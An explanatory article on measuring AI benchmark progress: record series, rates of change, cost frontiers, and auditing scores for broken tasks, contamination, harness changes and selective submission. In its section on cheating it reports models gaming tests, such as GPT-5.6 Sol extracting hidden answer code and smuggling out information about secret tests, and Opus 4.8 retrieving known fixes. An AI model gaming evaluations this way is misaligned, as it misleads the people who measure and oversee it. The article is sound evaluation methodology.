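# Measuring the pace of AI benchmark progress: records, acceleration, jerk and cost frontiers

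## What benchmark records are and what can be asked of them

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers and companies use to compare AI systems. As new systems come out every few weeks, the best score on a benchmark rises, and the shape of that rise makes up much of the public evidence on how fast AI is improving. Some people see steady growth, some see growth that is speeding up, and some think the scores no longer reflect anything that matters in real work. Judging between these views takes some knowledge of what a score is, how to calculate a rate of progress from a series of scores, and how far to trust the scores and the rate.

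### From a task to a record

The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation oversees the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. Each task puts an AI agent, a model that acts over many steps, into a game-like environment it has never seen, with no instructions. The agent has to work out the rules and the goal, then achieve it. Human testers solve essentially all of the environments, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. An agent's score is a percentage calculated from its performance.

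When OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, two scores on this benchmark circulated, 99.9% and 62.7%. Both came from the same model, but the runs used different harnesses. A harness is the software that presents the tasks during a test, supplies tools, limits attempts and controls how much of its earlier work the model can see. The higher score came from a setup that ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, which let Astra keep its internal reasoning from one move to the next. ARC Prize's Standard harness removes that reasoning after every move, so that models from different companies face the same conditions. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* points out that rival developers cannot use the adapter.

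A score therefore belongs to a model and a harness together. The 62.7% is the figure to use for comparing companies, while the 99.9% is useful for judging what Astra can do with software fitted to it. Neither score is enough to establish whether the model has general intelligence, since ARC Prize's puzzles are closed and deterministic, unlike the world.

A leaderboard is a public table that ranks systems by their scores on a benchmark, but it can hide differences in how each system was tested. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had beaten Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of multistep professional work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that the two models ran at different reasoning settings. Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, while Fable's covered 113 because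 the leaderboard left out nine tasks that used a fallback model. Astra's lead may well be real despite these differences.

The record, or state of the art, is the best score that any system has reached on a benchmark up to a given date. After Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, for example, a later model would have to beat that score to raise the record. Plotting only the scores that beat all earlier ones gives a record series, which never goes down.

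### Why one benchmark is not enough

A record series on a single benchmark is useful only for a short time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, by the journalist Timothy Lee (2026), traces scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of subjects from history to astronomy. Random guessing earns 25%, and the early model GPT-2 scored 32.4%. GPT-3 led with 43.9% when the test came out in 2020. GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, followed by GPT-4o with 88.7% in 2024 and GPT-4.1 with 90.2% in 2025.

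On those figures, scores rose by roughly 14 points a year up to 2023, then by 2.3, then by 1.5. The gains shrank because scores were close to the test's ceiling, so they don't show that AI progress had nearly stopped. About 6.5% of the test's questions contain errors, so no honest score can go much above 93%. This is called saturation, and benchmarks typically reach it within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) explains that weak and very weak models both score near the floor, so a benchmark separates models only while they are in its middle range.

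Two measures avoid this problem, and most work on the pace of progress now relies on one of them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score for each model, which Epoch AI estimates statistically from the model's results on many benchmarks. The time horizon, from the evaluation nonprofit METR, is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured as the time a skilled human needs to do the task.

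The ECI also shows which models a record series keeps and which it drops. In the values that Epoch AI published before it changed the index's method in November 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro took the lead in April 2026 with 161.71, and Claude Fable 5 passed it in June with 162.48. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161.06 and Claude Opus 5 scored 161.59. Either would have led the index at the start of April, but neither is in the record series. The order at the top is also uncertain. Fable 5 led GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.77 points, while Epoch's 90% interval for Fable 5 alone ran from 159.33 to 165.76.

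Records used to last longer. GPT-4 led the index for about a year after March 2023, and the next longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

### Four questions about a series of records

How fast do the records improve? Is that pace rising? Is the rise itself growing? And what does each level of performance cost?

The first three questions are about the first, second and third derivatives of the curve of best scores over time. A derivative is a rate of change. The first derivative is the speed of progress, in points per year. The second is acceleration, the rate at which the speed changes. The third is jerk, the rate at which the acceleration changes. For example, a car moving at a constant speed has no acceleration, and a car that gains speed at a constant rate has acceleration but no jerk.

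If scores are recorded at equal time intervals, subtraction is enough to find their pace, acceleration and jerk. Suppose the record on an invented benchmark is 10, 12, 16 and 24 in four successive years.

| Year | Record | Speed (gain on the year before) | Acceleration (change in speed) | Jerk (change in acceleration) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | | | |
| 2 | 12 | 2 | | |
| 3 | 16 | 4 | 2 | |
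| 4 | 24 | 8 | 4 | 2 |

Each column has one fewer entry than the column to its left. A single value for speed requires two records, acceleration requires three, and jerk requires four.

The distinction matters most for forecasting, because the same four numbers can give three different forecasts. If the speed stays at 8, the record in year 5 will be 32. If instead the acceleration stays at 4, the speed rises to 12 and the record to 36. If the jerk stays at 2, the acceleration rises to 6, the speed to 14 and the record to 38. A year later the three forecasts are 40, 52 and 60.

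The higher derivatives are also much more sensitive to errors. If the third score was really 17 but a fault in the test made it 16, the true speeds are 2, 5 and 7, the true accelerations are 3 and 2, and the true jerk is −1. A one-point error in one score has made a shrinking acceleration look like a growing one. Real scores routinely contain errors this large, and real records come at irregular dates, so analysts fit trends to many points instead of subtracting neighbouring scores.

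Whether a record is accelerating also depends on the scale. A time horizon that doubles every seven months gains more minutes in each period than in the one before, so it accelerates when measured in minutes. METR's chart uses a logarithmic scale, where each doubling takes up the same height, so the same series appears as a straight line with constant speed.

According to Epoch AI, the record on the ECI has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before they answer) appeared, against 6 points a year for models of the older kind. Epoch chose the scale for convenience, so the points have no meaning in isolation, but the two rates can be compared.

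On the second question, Epoch AI found that the frontier of its index moved by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. That ratio of about 1.9 differs from the other split's 2.3 because this split is by date and the other was by type of model. Epoch also found a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon, dated to October 2024. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by METR's staff, had already put the doubling time at about seven months since 2019 and added that the trend might have sped up since 2024.

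Later estimates are harder to interpret. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, could complete 12-hour tasks, about twice the previous leader's figure, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR had little evidence for setting an upper limit. Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration in those months was real or a statistical artefact.

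The third question has the highest stakes and the least data. Acceleration would compound if AI systems sped up AI research and the resulting better systems sped it up further. The researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that, if this happens, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. That conclusion depends on whether acceleration compounds, which is a claim about more than speed.

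Benchmark records leave out cost. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam at less than a third of the cost. A record series would include the 5.2-point gain but not the fall in cost. On the coding benchmark FrontierCode 2.0, it would omit the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol, which finished within half a point of GPT-6.2 Astra at about a fifth of the cost. These are the developer's own figures, but they show why answering the fourth question requires a separate tool, the Pareto frontier. This is the set of systems that no other system beats on performance or cost without losing on the other.

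### Who uses the answers

Forecasters use benchmark records the most. The AI Futures Project drew on the time horizon for its AI 2027 scenario, a much-discussed forecast of AI rapidly taking over research work, and for later updates. Others bet directly on records. Manifold's prediction market *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* is tied to a forecasting survey by the group AI Digest. In one undated snapshot, traders gave the most weight, 29%, to a score between 170 and 175. Under the market's rules, if Epoch revises its method, the newest official scores count, and the person settling the bet may adjust them or declare the question ambiguous. Epoch revised its method on November 4, 2026, moving the index to a Bayesian model.

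People disagree about how well forecasts of this kind apply to real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that extrapolations from benchmarks greatly overstate the length of research tasks that AI can handle inside companies. He cites OpenAI's internal data, in which the length of tasks that AI completes with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than AI 2027 or an extended METR trend would predict.

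METR has partly addressed this objection. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports new measurements on longer and more open-ended tasks. One task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. In the same month, Epoch gave six models real tasks from its office. None met its standard for an employee, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on the ECI (Epoch AI, *Our latest work*). A rising record is good evidence of improvement on tasks that a computer or a marking scheme can check, but weaker evidence of improvement on other tasks.

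Laboratories use measures of pace to set safety thresholds. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". As Cotra describes the version in force since July 2026, Anthropic meets the threshold when two conditions hold. First, overall capabilities progress is running, or Anthropic expects it to run, at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to AI research. Second, the cause is plausibly the automation of that research rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs. Anthropic therefore has to measure the pace of progress to apply the first condition. In the filing for its stock market listing, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

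ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR, which examined the question from inside Anthropic, found the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic's policy uses a different baseline, so the factor of two does not by itself show that the company has exceeded the policy's threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, thinks it has. Outsiders will struggle to check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

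OpenAI's comparable threshold concerns what a model can do. According to a passage quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model it has released to the public that meets its "High" level for AI self-improvement.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in response to METR's study that the rate of AI progress determines how quickly the risks from advanced models grow, and that policy makers find it hard to gauge that rate because most of the research happens inside the laboratories. Public benchmark scores are a partial substitute for inside information. Ho and colleagues suggest that these scores could give early warning of faster progress. In simulations with synthetic data, their method reliably detected a twofold speed-up within two to three months, though they caution that a real speed-up might be more gradual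 than the single sudden change they simulated.

### The order of the work

An analyst who wants these answers first checks that the scores are sound and come from comparable conditions, then keeps only those that beat every earlier one. The analyst next chooses a scale on which a point means the same at the bottom as at the top, and joins several benchmarks into one series long enough to show a trend. The analyst can then estimate the speed of progress from that series, test whether it has changed, and test whether the change is itself growing. If progress has sped up, the size of the speed-up is evidence about whether AI is now driving AI research. Cost comes last because it needs a second set of data. The analyst plots performance against price, draws the frontier, and tracks how it moves.

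## Checking that the scores are comparable and real

Errors in benchmark scores distort a measure of pace when they grow or shrink over time, because the change in the error becomes part of the slope. An error that affects every model equally has no such effect. If a faulty test takes five points off every score, the gaps between successive records are still correct, and so is the speed calculated from them. Most faults in AI benchmarks do change over time, because they affect new models more than old ones or appear when somebody alters the test.

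### Broken tasks

A task is broken when its grading doesn't match its instructions. Coding benchmarks are prone to this because their tasks come from the history of real software projects. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that OpenAI selected in 2024, gives a model a bug report and the code as it stood before the fix. The model succeeds if its change passes the project's tests, which the model never sees. But the project's programmers wrote those tests for one fix, and a different correct fix can fail them.

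OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's tasks, chosen because o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details missing from the task description, such as a specific function name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features the description didn't mention. One task's description covered a single fix, while its tests covered three.

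The 59.4% applies only to this hard subset and comes to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the whole benchmark. If no model could pass any of them honestly, the highest honest score would be 83.6%. The record was already close to that limit, having risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit. Overly strict tests like these flatten the end of a curve, as the faulty questions in MMLU do.

OpenAI recommended that developers move to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same type, and then audited it too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes the audit. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then inspected the code and ran the tests for each flagged task, and a researcher made the final judgment. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the public tasks). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and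 found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

Some of these faults raise scores. The engineers found that the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks was that the tests let incomplete fixes pass, while the agents found this in 4.1%. The record score also shows that models were passing broken tasks. It rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but if 30% of the tasks rejected every honest answer, no honest score could exceed 70%.

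OpenAI competes on the benchmarks it audited. Its reviewers also looked only at tasks that the filter had flagged, so the other 445 could contain faults too. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a similar result from an outside audit of the whole set, in which 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable. Without the tests that were too lenient, OpenAI's two counts fall to roughly 23% and 25%.

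Mathematics benchmarks have the same problem, although their answers look easier to mark. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard unpublished questions. Human reviewers then went through the set, and the June 12 update addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338, including 43 in Tier 4, the hardest group.

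The correction raised scores and left the rankings broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which relays Epoch's posts. A chart that joins old-version scores to new-version scores would therefore show a jump in June 2026 that doesn't reflect better models. The fix is to run earlier record holders on the corrected set, as Epoch did for a selection of notable models. Without those reruns, the corrected version has to start a new series.

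To find broken tasks, an analyst can begin with those that strong models repeatedly fail, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified. This finds tests that are too strict, but finding tests that are too lenient also requires reading a sample of the passing solutions.

### Contamination

Contamination means that a benchmark's tasks or solutions were in a model's training data. It usually raises scores, and it tends to raise them more for later models because copies of the benchmark spread across the web over time. The score curve then rises faster than real progress, or keeps rising after real progress on the benchmark has stopped.

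OpenAI first noticed the contamination when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that it considered almost impossible. One task's tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description didn't mention. In its reasoning, the model recalled that a later version of the software had introduced such a parameter. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points on the 500-task benchmark, slightly more than the record had gained in the previous six months. OpenAI did not estimate how much of that gain came from contamination, but the effect could plausibly have been as large as the gain itself.

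OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, with 15 turns per task, to get them to output details they could only have learned in training. A second model graded the answers, and for the worst cases another model checked that GPT-5 had not supplied the details itself. All three tested models reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the description for at least some tasks. Given only the ID number of a task, Gemini reproduced the task's description and fix.

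A probe like this can show that a model was exposed to a task before, but not how many points the exposure added to its score, since the model might have solved the task anyway. The same probe found fewer and milder cases on SWE-Bench Pro, and no model recited a complete fix word for word.

Keeping the tasks private is the best defence, though its value depends on who has access. Epoch AI discloses that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to a subset of the problems. A useful check is to compare the developer's scores on the problems it can and can't see, then see whether rival models show the same gap.

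### A change of harness

A new harness creates a step in the curve on the date it comes into use. The step is usually upward, since developers build harnesses to get better performance from their models.

GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3, 62.7% and 99.9%, show how large the step between harnesses can be. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for six levels of reasoning effort on each harness. At maximum effort, Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness and 98.6% on the provider adapter. The 99.9% came from a lower effort level on the adapter, so the two scores differ in reasoning setting as well as harness. The setting made little difference on the adapter, where Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning turned off, but scores on the Standard harness ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%.

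Only Astra's 62.7% is comparable with the earlier records, because it also came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9%, which came from an adapter, with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on the Standard harness, so Astra's gain over it is 32.5 points. Using the adapter score instead more than doubles that gain, to 69.7 points.

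Older models also benefit from better harnesses. TNW reports that Opus 5 cleared every level with a harness Nvidia built. If a series changes harness between Opus 5 and Astra, part of the improvement it shows was also available to Opus 5.

An analyst can still use the adapter score to start a second series, since ARC Prize now reports labeled results from both harnesses. To join it to an older series, somebody has to run at least one earlier record holder in the new harness and measure how much of the jump remains.

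### Cheating by the tested model

A model can also get a high score by cheating, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected cheating at a higher rate than for any other public model it had run in the same harness. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests.

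METR calculated Sol's time horizon under three rules for counting these attempts.

| Rule for cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | What the rule assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model could not have solved those tasks honestly |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | The model would have done as well on those tasks as the remaining data suggest |
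| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given | Beating the test is as good as doing the task |

The first assumption is too harsh if a model sometimes cheats on tasks it could have solved. The last assumption can't be right for a measure of useful work. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the interval is so wide. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

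The choice of rule determines whether Sol belongs in the record series. At 11.3 hours, it is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. At 71 hours, it would be far ahead of both. The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is about 4.6 doublings, or more than two and a half years of progress at one doubling every seven months.

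METR concluded, partly from other benchmark scores and partly from the long-term trend, that Sol's software abilities were not significantly beyond those of other leading models. This approach is sensible for judging one model's risks. But an analyst testing whether the trend has changed can't use the trend to decide which scores to believe, because that would remove the points that might show a change.

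A better approach is to make the cheating impossible and rerun the test. On SWE-Bench Pro, some models found the original fix in the project's change history. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that the analysis firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings for this reason. According to the software vendor Hyrax (2026), Cursor, which makes a coding tool, found that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successes at its maximum setting came from retrieving the fix. When Cursor closed off the history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

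If the 63% applies to the run that scored 87.1%, we can compare METR's three rules with an actual rerun. Counting the retrieved fixes as successes gives 87.1%. Counting them as failures leaves 37% of the successes, for a score of about 32%. Discarding them gives about 71%, since 32 of the remaining 45 points are successes. The rerun gave 73.0%, so the model could solve most of the tasks whose fixes it had looked up. Discarding worked well here because the remaining attempts still represented the benchmark. It did not work well in METR's test because it removed some of the longest tasks altogether.

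Undetected cheating counts as success under every scoring rule, so the curve steepens if newer models cheat more or their cheating is harder to detect. METR notes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so changing a prompt can change the score even when the tasks stay the same.

### Selective submission

Some leaderboards let a developer test many versions of a model in private and publish only one. The best-known is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, where visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into ratings. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about two million of these comparisons. They found that Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4 and that Google tested ten between January and March 2025. They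 found no private tests by academic laboratories.

Every rating contains some noise, so the best of many ratings tends to be too high. To show this, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a small model, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model received ratings of 1059 and 1097.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes the size of the effect. LMArena points out that the ratings of the identical copies have overlapping error margins, so the difference between them is ordinary noise. It estimates that 50 private tests add about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and says this gain fades to zero as new votes come in. It also rejects the charge of a secret policy, since it published its rules on unreleased models in March 2024.

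The operators have the stronger argument about the size of the effect. The paper gives the simulated gain as about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for twenty in another, and the result depends on how much variation the simulation assumes. But there is no doubt that the effect exists, and even 11 points can decide who holds a record when the leaders are close. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, and several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard.

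The tested model may also differ from the released one. In April 2025 LMArena said that the Llama 4 Maverick on its leaderboard was a version Meta had customised to appeal to human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena then added the publicly available version.

Arena has since tightened its rules. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, since September 2025 the site has marked a score as preliminary if the model was tested anonymously before its release, and it keeps the mark until enough new votes arrive. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the policy as of April 30, 2026, also requires developers whose models appear on the site shortly before public release to confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. But developers may still test several versions in private and see the results without publishing them, a practice Singh and colleagues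 had wanted Arena to end. The policy also doesn't say how many new votes are enough.

Arena's past scores can change too. In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from a new source and adding older votes of the same type. In July it recalculated Claude Fable 5's ratings on four leaderboards from votes cast since the start of that month. Anyone building a record series from Arena should save a dated copy of each score.

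### Self-reported and independent scores

A developer chooses the harness, reasoning setting, task set and publication date for the scores it reports, and each choice can favour its own model. A series of record scores that mixes developers' scores with independent ones will therefore tend to rise too much wherever a developer's score enters.

GPT-5.6 Sol's official score on ARC-AGI-3 was 7.8%, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported 38.3% for the same model. OpenAI used the benchmark's public tasks, on which Sol scored 13.3% with the official harness, so the change of tasks accounts for the rise from 7.8% to 13.3%, a factor of 1.7. OpenAI's own harness accounts for the remaining rise to 38.3%, a factor of 2.9.

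OpenAI was open about all this, and it had a reasonable argument. Its products keep the model's reasoning from one step to the next and summarise a long history, whereas the official harness dropped the oldest messages. The 38.3% may well be a fair measure of Sol, but like Astra's adapter score, it can't be used in a series of Standard harness scores.

Developers also report their rivals' scores. When OpenAI launched Astra on September 3, 2026, its table listed Claude Fable 5.1 at 87.8% on FrontierMath Tier 4. The figure was 78% three hours later and 83% by the next day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026). Tier 4 has only 43 problems, two of which are public and normally don't count. The three figures match 36, 32 and 34 correct answers out of the remaining 41, so they differ by at most four problems. OpenAI told Fortune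 that noise of a few percentage points is normal in most evaluations. On a test this small, a lead of one or two problems is weak evidence of a record.

An outside evaluation may be only partly independent. METR ran its own tests on Sol, but a confidentiality agreement gave OpenAI's communications and legal teams the right to approve the published account. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, and cautions the public against relying on the evaluation as formal oversight.

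The most convincing check is for an outsider to reproduce a developer's figure and then test every model the same way. The Center for AI Safety did the first part in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, reproducing OpenAI's reported figures for GPT-5.4 to validate its own setup. A match shows that the two setups agree, but it can't reveal faults in the benchmark that any setup would reproduce, and SWE-Bench Pro turned out to have such faults.

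### An acceptance checklist

Before a score enters a series, the analyst should be able to answer these questions.

1. Which version of the benchmark produced the score? If the tasks or the marking have changed since the last record, rescore the earlier record holders or start a new series.
2. Has anyone outside the developer audited the tasks? If not, read a sample of failures and passes.
3. Could the model have met the tasks in training? If the tasks were public, look for a contamination probe or a score on private tasks.
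4. Did the previous record holder run on the same tasks, with the same harness and tools? Write down the reasoning setting for both.
5. How did the testers look for cheating, and how did they count it? If the counting rule decides whether the score is a record, enter the score as a range.
6. How many versions did the developer test, and is the tested version the one it released? Leave a preliminary score out until it settles.
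7. Who ran the test? Prefer an independent run, mark a self-reported score as such, and convert a narrow lead into a number of tasks before calling it a record.

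## Building the series of records

An analyst with sound, comparable scores can turn them into a record series in a few minutes by computing a running maximum in a spreadsheet. The analyst also has to decide how to date each model, which models to include and which edition of the scores to use. Each decision can change which model holds the record and how fast the record seems to rise.

### The running maximum

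1. List every model with its date and score.
2. Sort the list by date. Where several models share a date, keep only the one with the highest score.
3. Go down the list and compare each score with the highest so far. If the new score is higher, keep the model and update the record. Otherwise drop it.

The table applies these steps to twelve models. The scores are Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) values that Epoch AI published with data from September 1, 2026, before it changed the index's method.

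| Release date | Model | ECI | Record so far | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 7, 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.00 | 150.00 | yes |
| Sep 29, 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 146.93 | 150.00 | no |
| Oct 7, 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 150.29 | 150.29 | yes |
| Nov 13, 2025 | GPT-5.1 | 149.63 | 150.29 | no |
| Nov 18, 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.06 | 153.06 | yes |
| Nov 24, 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 149.97 | 153.06 | no |
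| Dec 11, 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 153.31 | 155.07 | no (same day as GPT-5.2 Pro) |
| Dec 11, 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.07 | 155.07 | yes |
| Feb 5, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 154.98 | 156.22 | no (same day as GPT-5.3 Codex) |
| Feb 5, 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.22 | 156.22 | yes |
| Feb 19, 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 154.61 | 156.22 | no |
| Mar 5, 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.55 | 158.55 | yes |

Six of the twelve models remain. GPT-5.2 beat Gemini 3 Pro's record, but GPT-5.2 Pro came out on the same day with a higher score. Claude Opus 4.6 would have missed the record by 0.09 points even if no other model had come out that day.

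Filtering Epoch's table on the column that marks state-of-the-art models gives the wrong series, because Epoch tracks the best reasoning model and the best non-reasoning model separately. GPT-4.5, for example, is marked for scoring 137.63 in February 2025, when o1 had already reached 142.67. Five of the 23 marked models never led overall. Removing them leaves 18 records, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

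### Choosing the date

A model's announcement, release and test dates may be months apart. OpenAI announced o3 on December 20, 2024 and released it on April 16, 2025. At the start of 2025, the record was therefore o1's 142.67 by release date but o3's 147.06 by announcement date. The difference of 4.4 points equals nearly four months of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came out between o3's announcement and release and scored 144.63, sets a record only if the series uses release dates.

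The release date is usually better than the announcement date, because the score is for the version that outsiders could test. Epoch's o3 score comes from the April version, so dating it to December would assume that OpenAI changed nothing relevant in four months. The test date is the worst of the three, since it depends on the evaluator's schedule. Epoch ran GPT-5.5 Pro before its release, and evaluators often run old models on new benchmarks years later. If scores were dated by test, a former record holder tested that late would look like a weak new model.

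Even release dates need checking, especially for models near the record. An edition of Epoch AI's index with data to December 2025 had a single entry for Gemini 1.5 Pro, dated May 24, 2024, with a score of 132.32. That score was the record for the summer of 2024 and kept Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 130.00 in June, from being a record. The September 2026 edition has two entries for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 127.17 for the May version and 132.69 for a version released on September 24. Neither is a record, the later one because o1-mini had scored 136.64 on September 12, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet becomes the summer's record holder.

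The high score evidently belonged to the later version. The older entry placed a four-point gain in May 2024, weeks after faster progress began according to Epoch's analysis of that edition.

Unreleased models have no release date, so an analyst who includes them has to use the date of the announcement or paper. The unreleased models Gopher, GLaM and Megatron-Turing NLG set the first three records in the December 2025 edition, which went back to 2021. Without them, the series starts with OpenAI's InstructGPT.

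Whether to include unreleased models depends on the question. A series of released models tracks what people can use, while one that includes unreleased models comes closer to what laboratories can build. But the second series also depends on what laboratories choose to disclose. If they start publishing scores for internal models that they used to keep private, the record rises faster even if their research hasn't sped up. An analyst who wants to measure both should keep two separate series.

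### Four ways to prepare the data

In April 2026, Epoch AI's researchers prepared each of their data sets in four ways, defined in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), to see whether the choice of method affected their results.

The default mode, "SOTA on release", is the running maximum described above, with one data point for each record. It prevents small, cheap models from pulling the trend down, but it gives every record equal weight in a fit, however long the record lasted. In the September 2026 table, 13 of the 18 records (72%) came from o1-mini and its successors, but those records cover 54% of the time between the first record and the last.

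"Named releases" are the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without minor variants. A model enters this series whatever its score, so a lucky result doesn't affect whether it counts, and a company can't add data points by releasing many variants. However, the series depends on the names companies choose, and it would probably leave out the Pro and Codex models that hold four of the six records in the table above.

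"Daily max" assigns each day the record score as of that day. The value for November 1, 2025, for example, is GPT-5 Pro's 150.29. Periods without a new record therefore count in proportion to their length, and GPT-4's long lead supplies about a year of points. Those points all repeat one measurement, so an analyst who treats them as independent will be far too confident in the result. To test how stable its findings were, Epoch removed whole blocks of consecutive days, each a tenth of the data, instead of single days.

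The "daily interpolated" mode also has a value for every day, but it draws a straight line from each record to the next. GPT-5 Pro set a record of 150.29, and Gemini 3 Pro beat it by 2.77 points 42 days later. November 1 came 25 days after GPT-5 Pro's record, so the value for that day is 150.29 plus 25/42 of 2.77, or 151.94. Epoch included this mode because more frequent releases can look like faster progress.

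In a hypothetical example, the score of a laboratory's best internal model rises by exactly one point a month, starting from 100. The laboratory releases its best model every January for the first two years and every month after that.

| Year | Average of daily max | Gain | Average of daily interpolated | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | | 106 | |
| 2 | 112 | 12 | 118 | 12 |
| 3 | 129.5 | 17.5 | 130 | 12 |
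| 4 | 141.5 | 12 | 142 | 12 |

In the first two years, the public record falls further behind the internal model each month until the next release. In year 3, monthly releases remove most of that delay, so the daily max rises by 17.5 points, although the internal model improves by the usual 12. In year 4 the gain returns to normal. Progress therefore appears to accelerate over the first three years and slow down over the last two.

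Interpolation removes the illusion by using later information. The value for November 1 depends on a model that came out on November 18, so nobody could have calculated it at the time. Interpolation also gives no values for the days since the latest record, so it is better suited to studying past progress than to tracking current progress. Epoch reports that its main conclusions held in all four modes.

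### How noise raises the record

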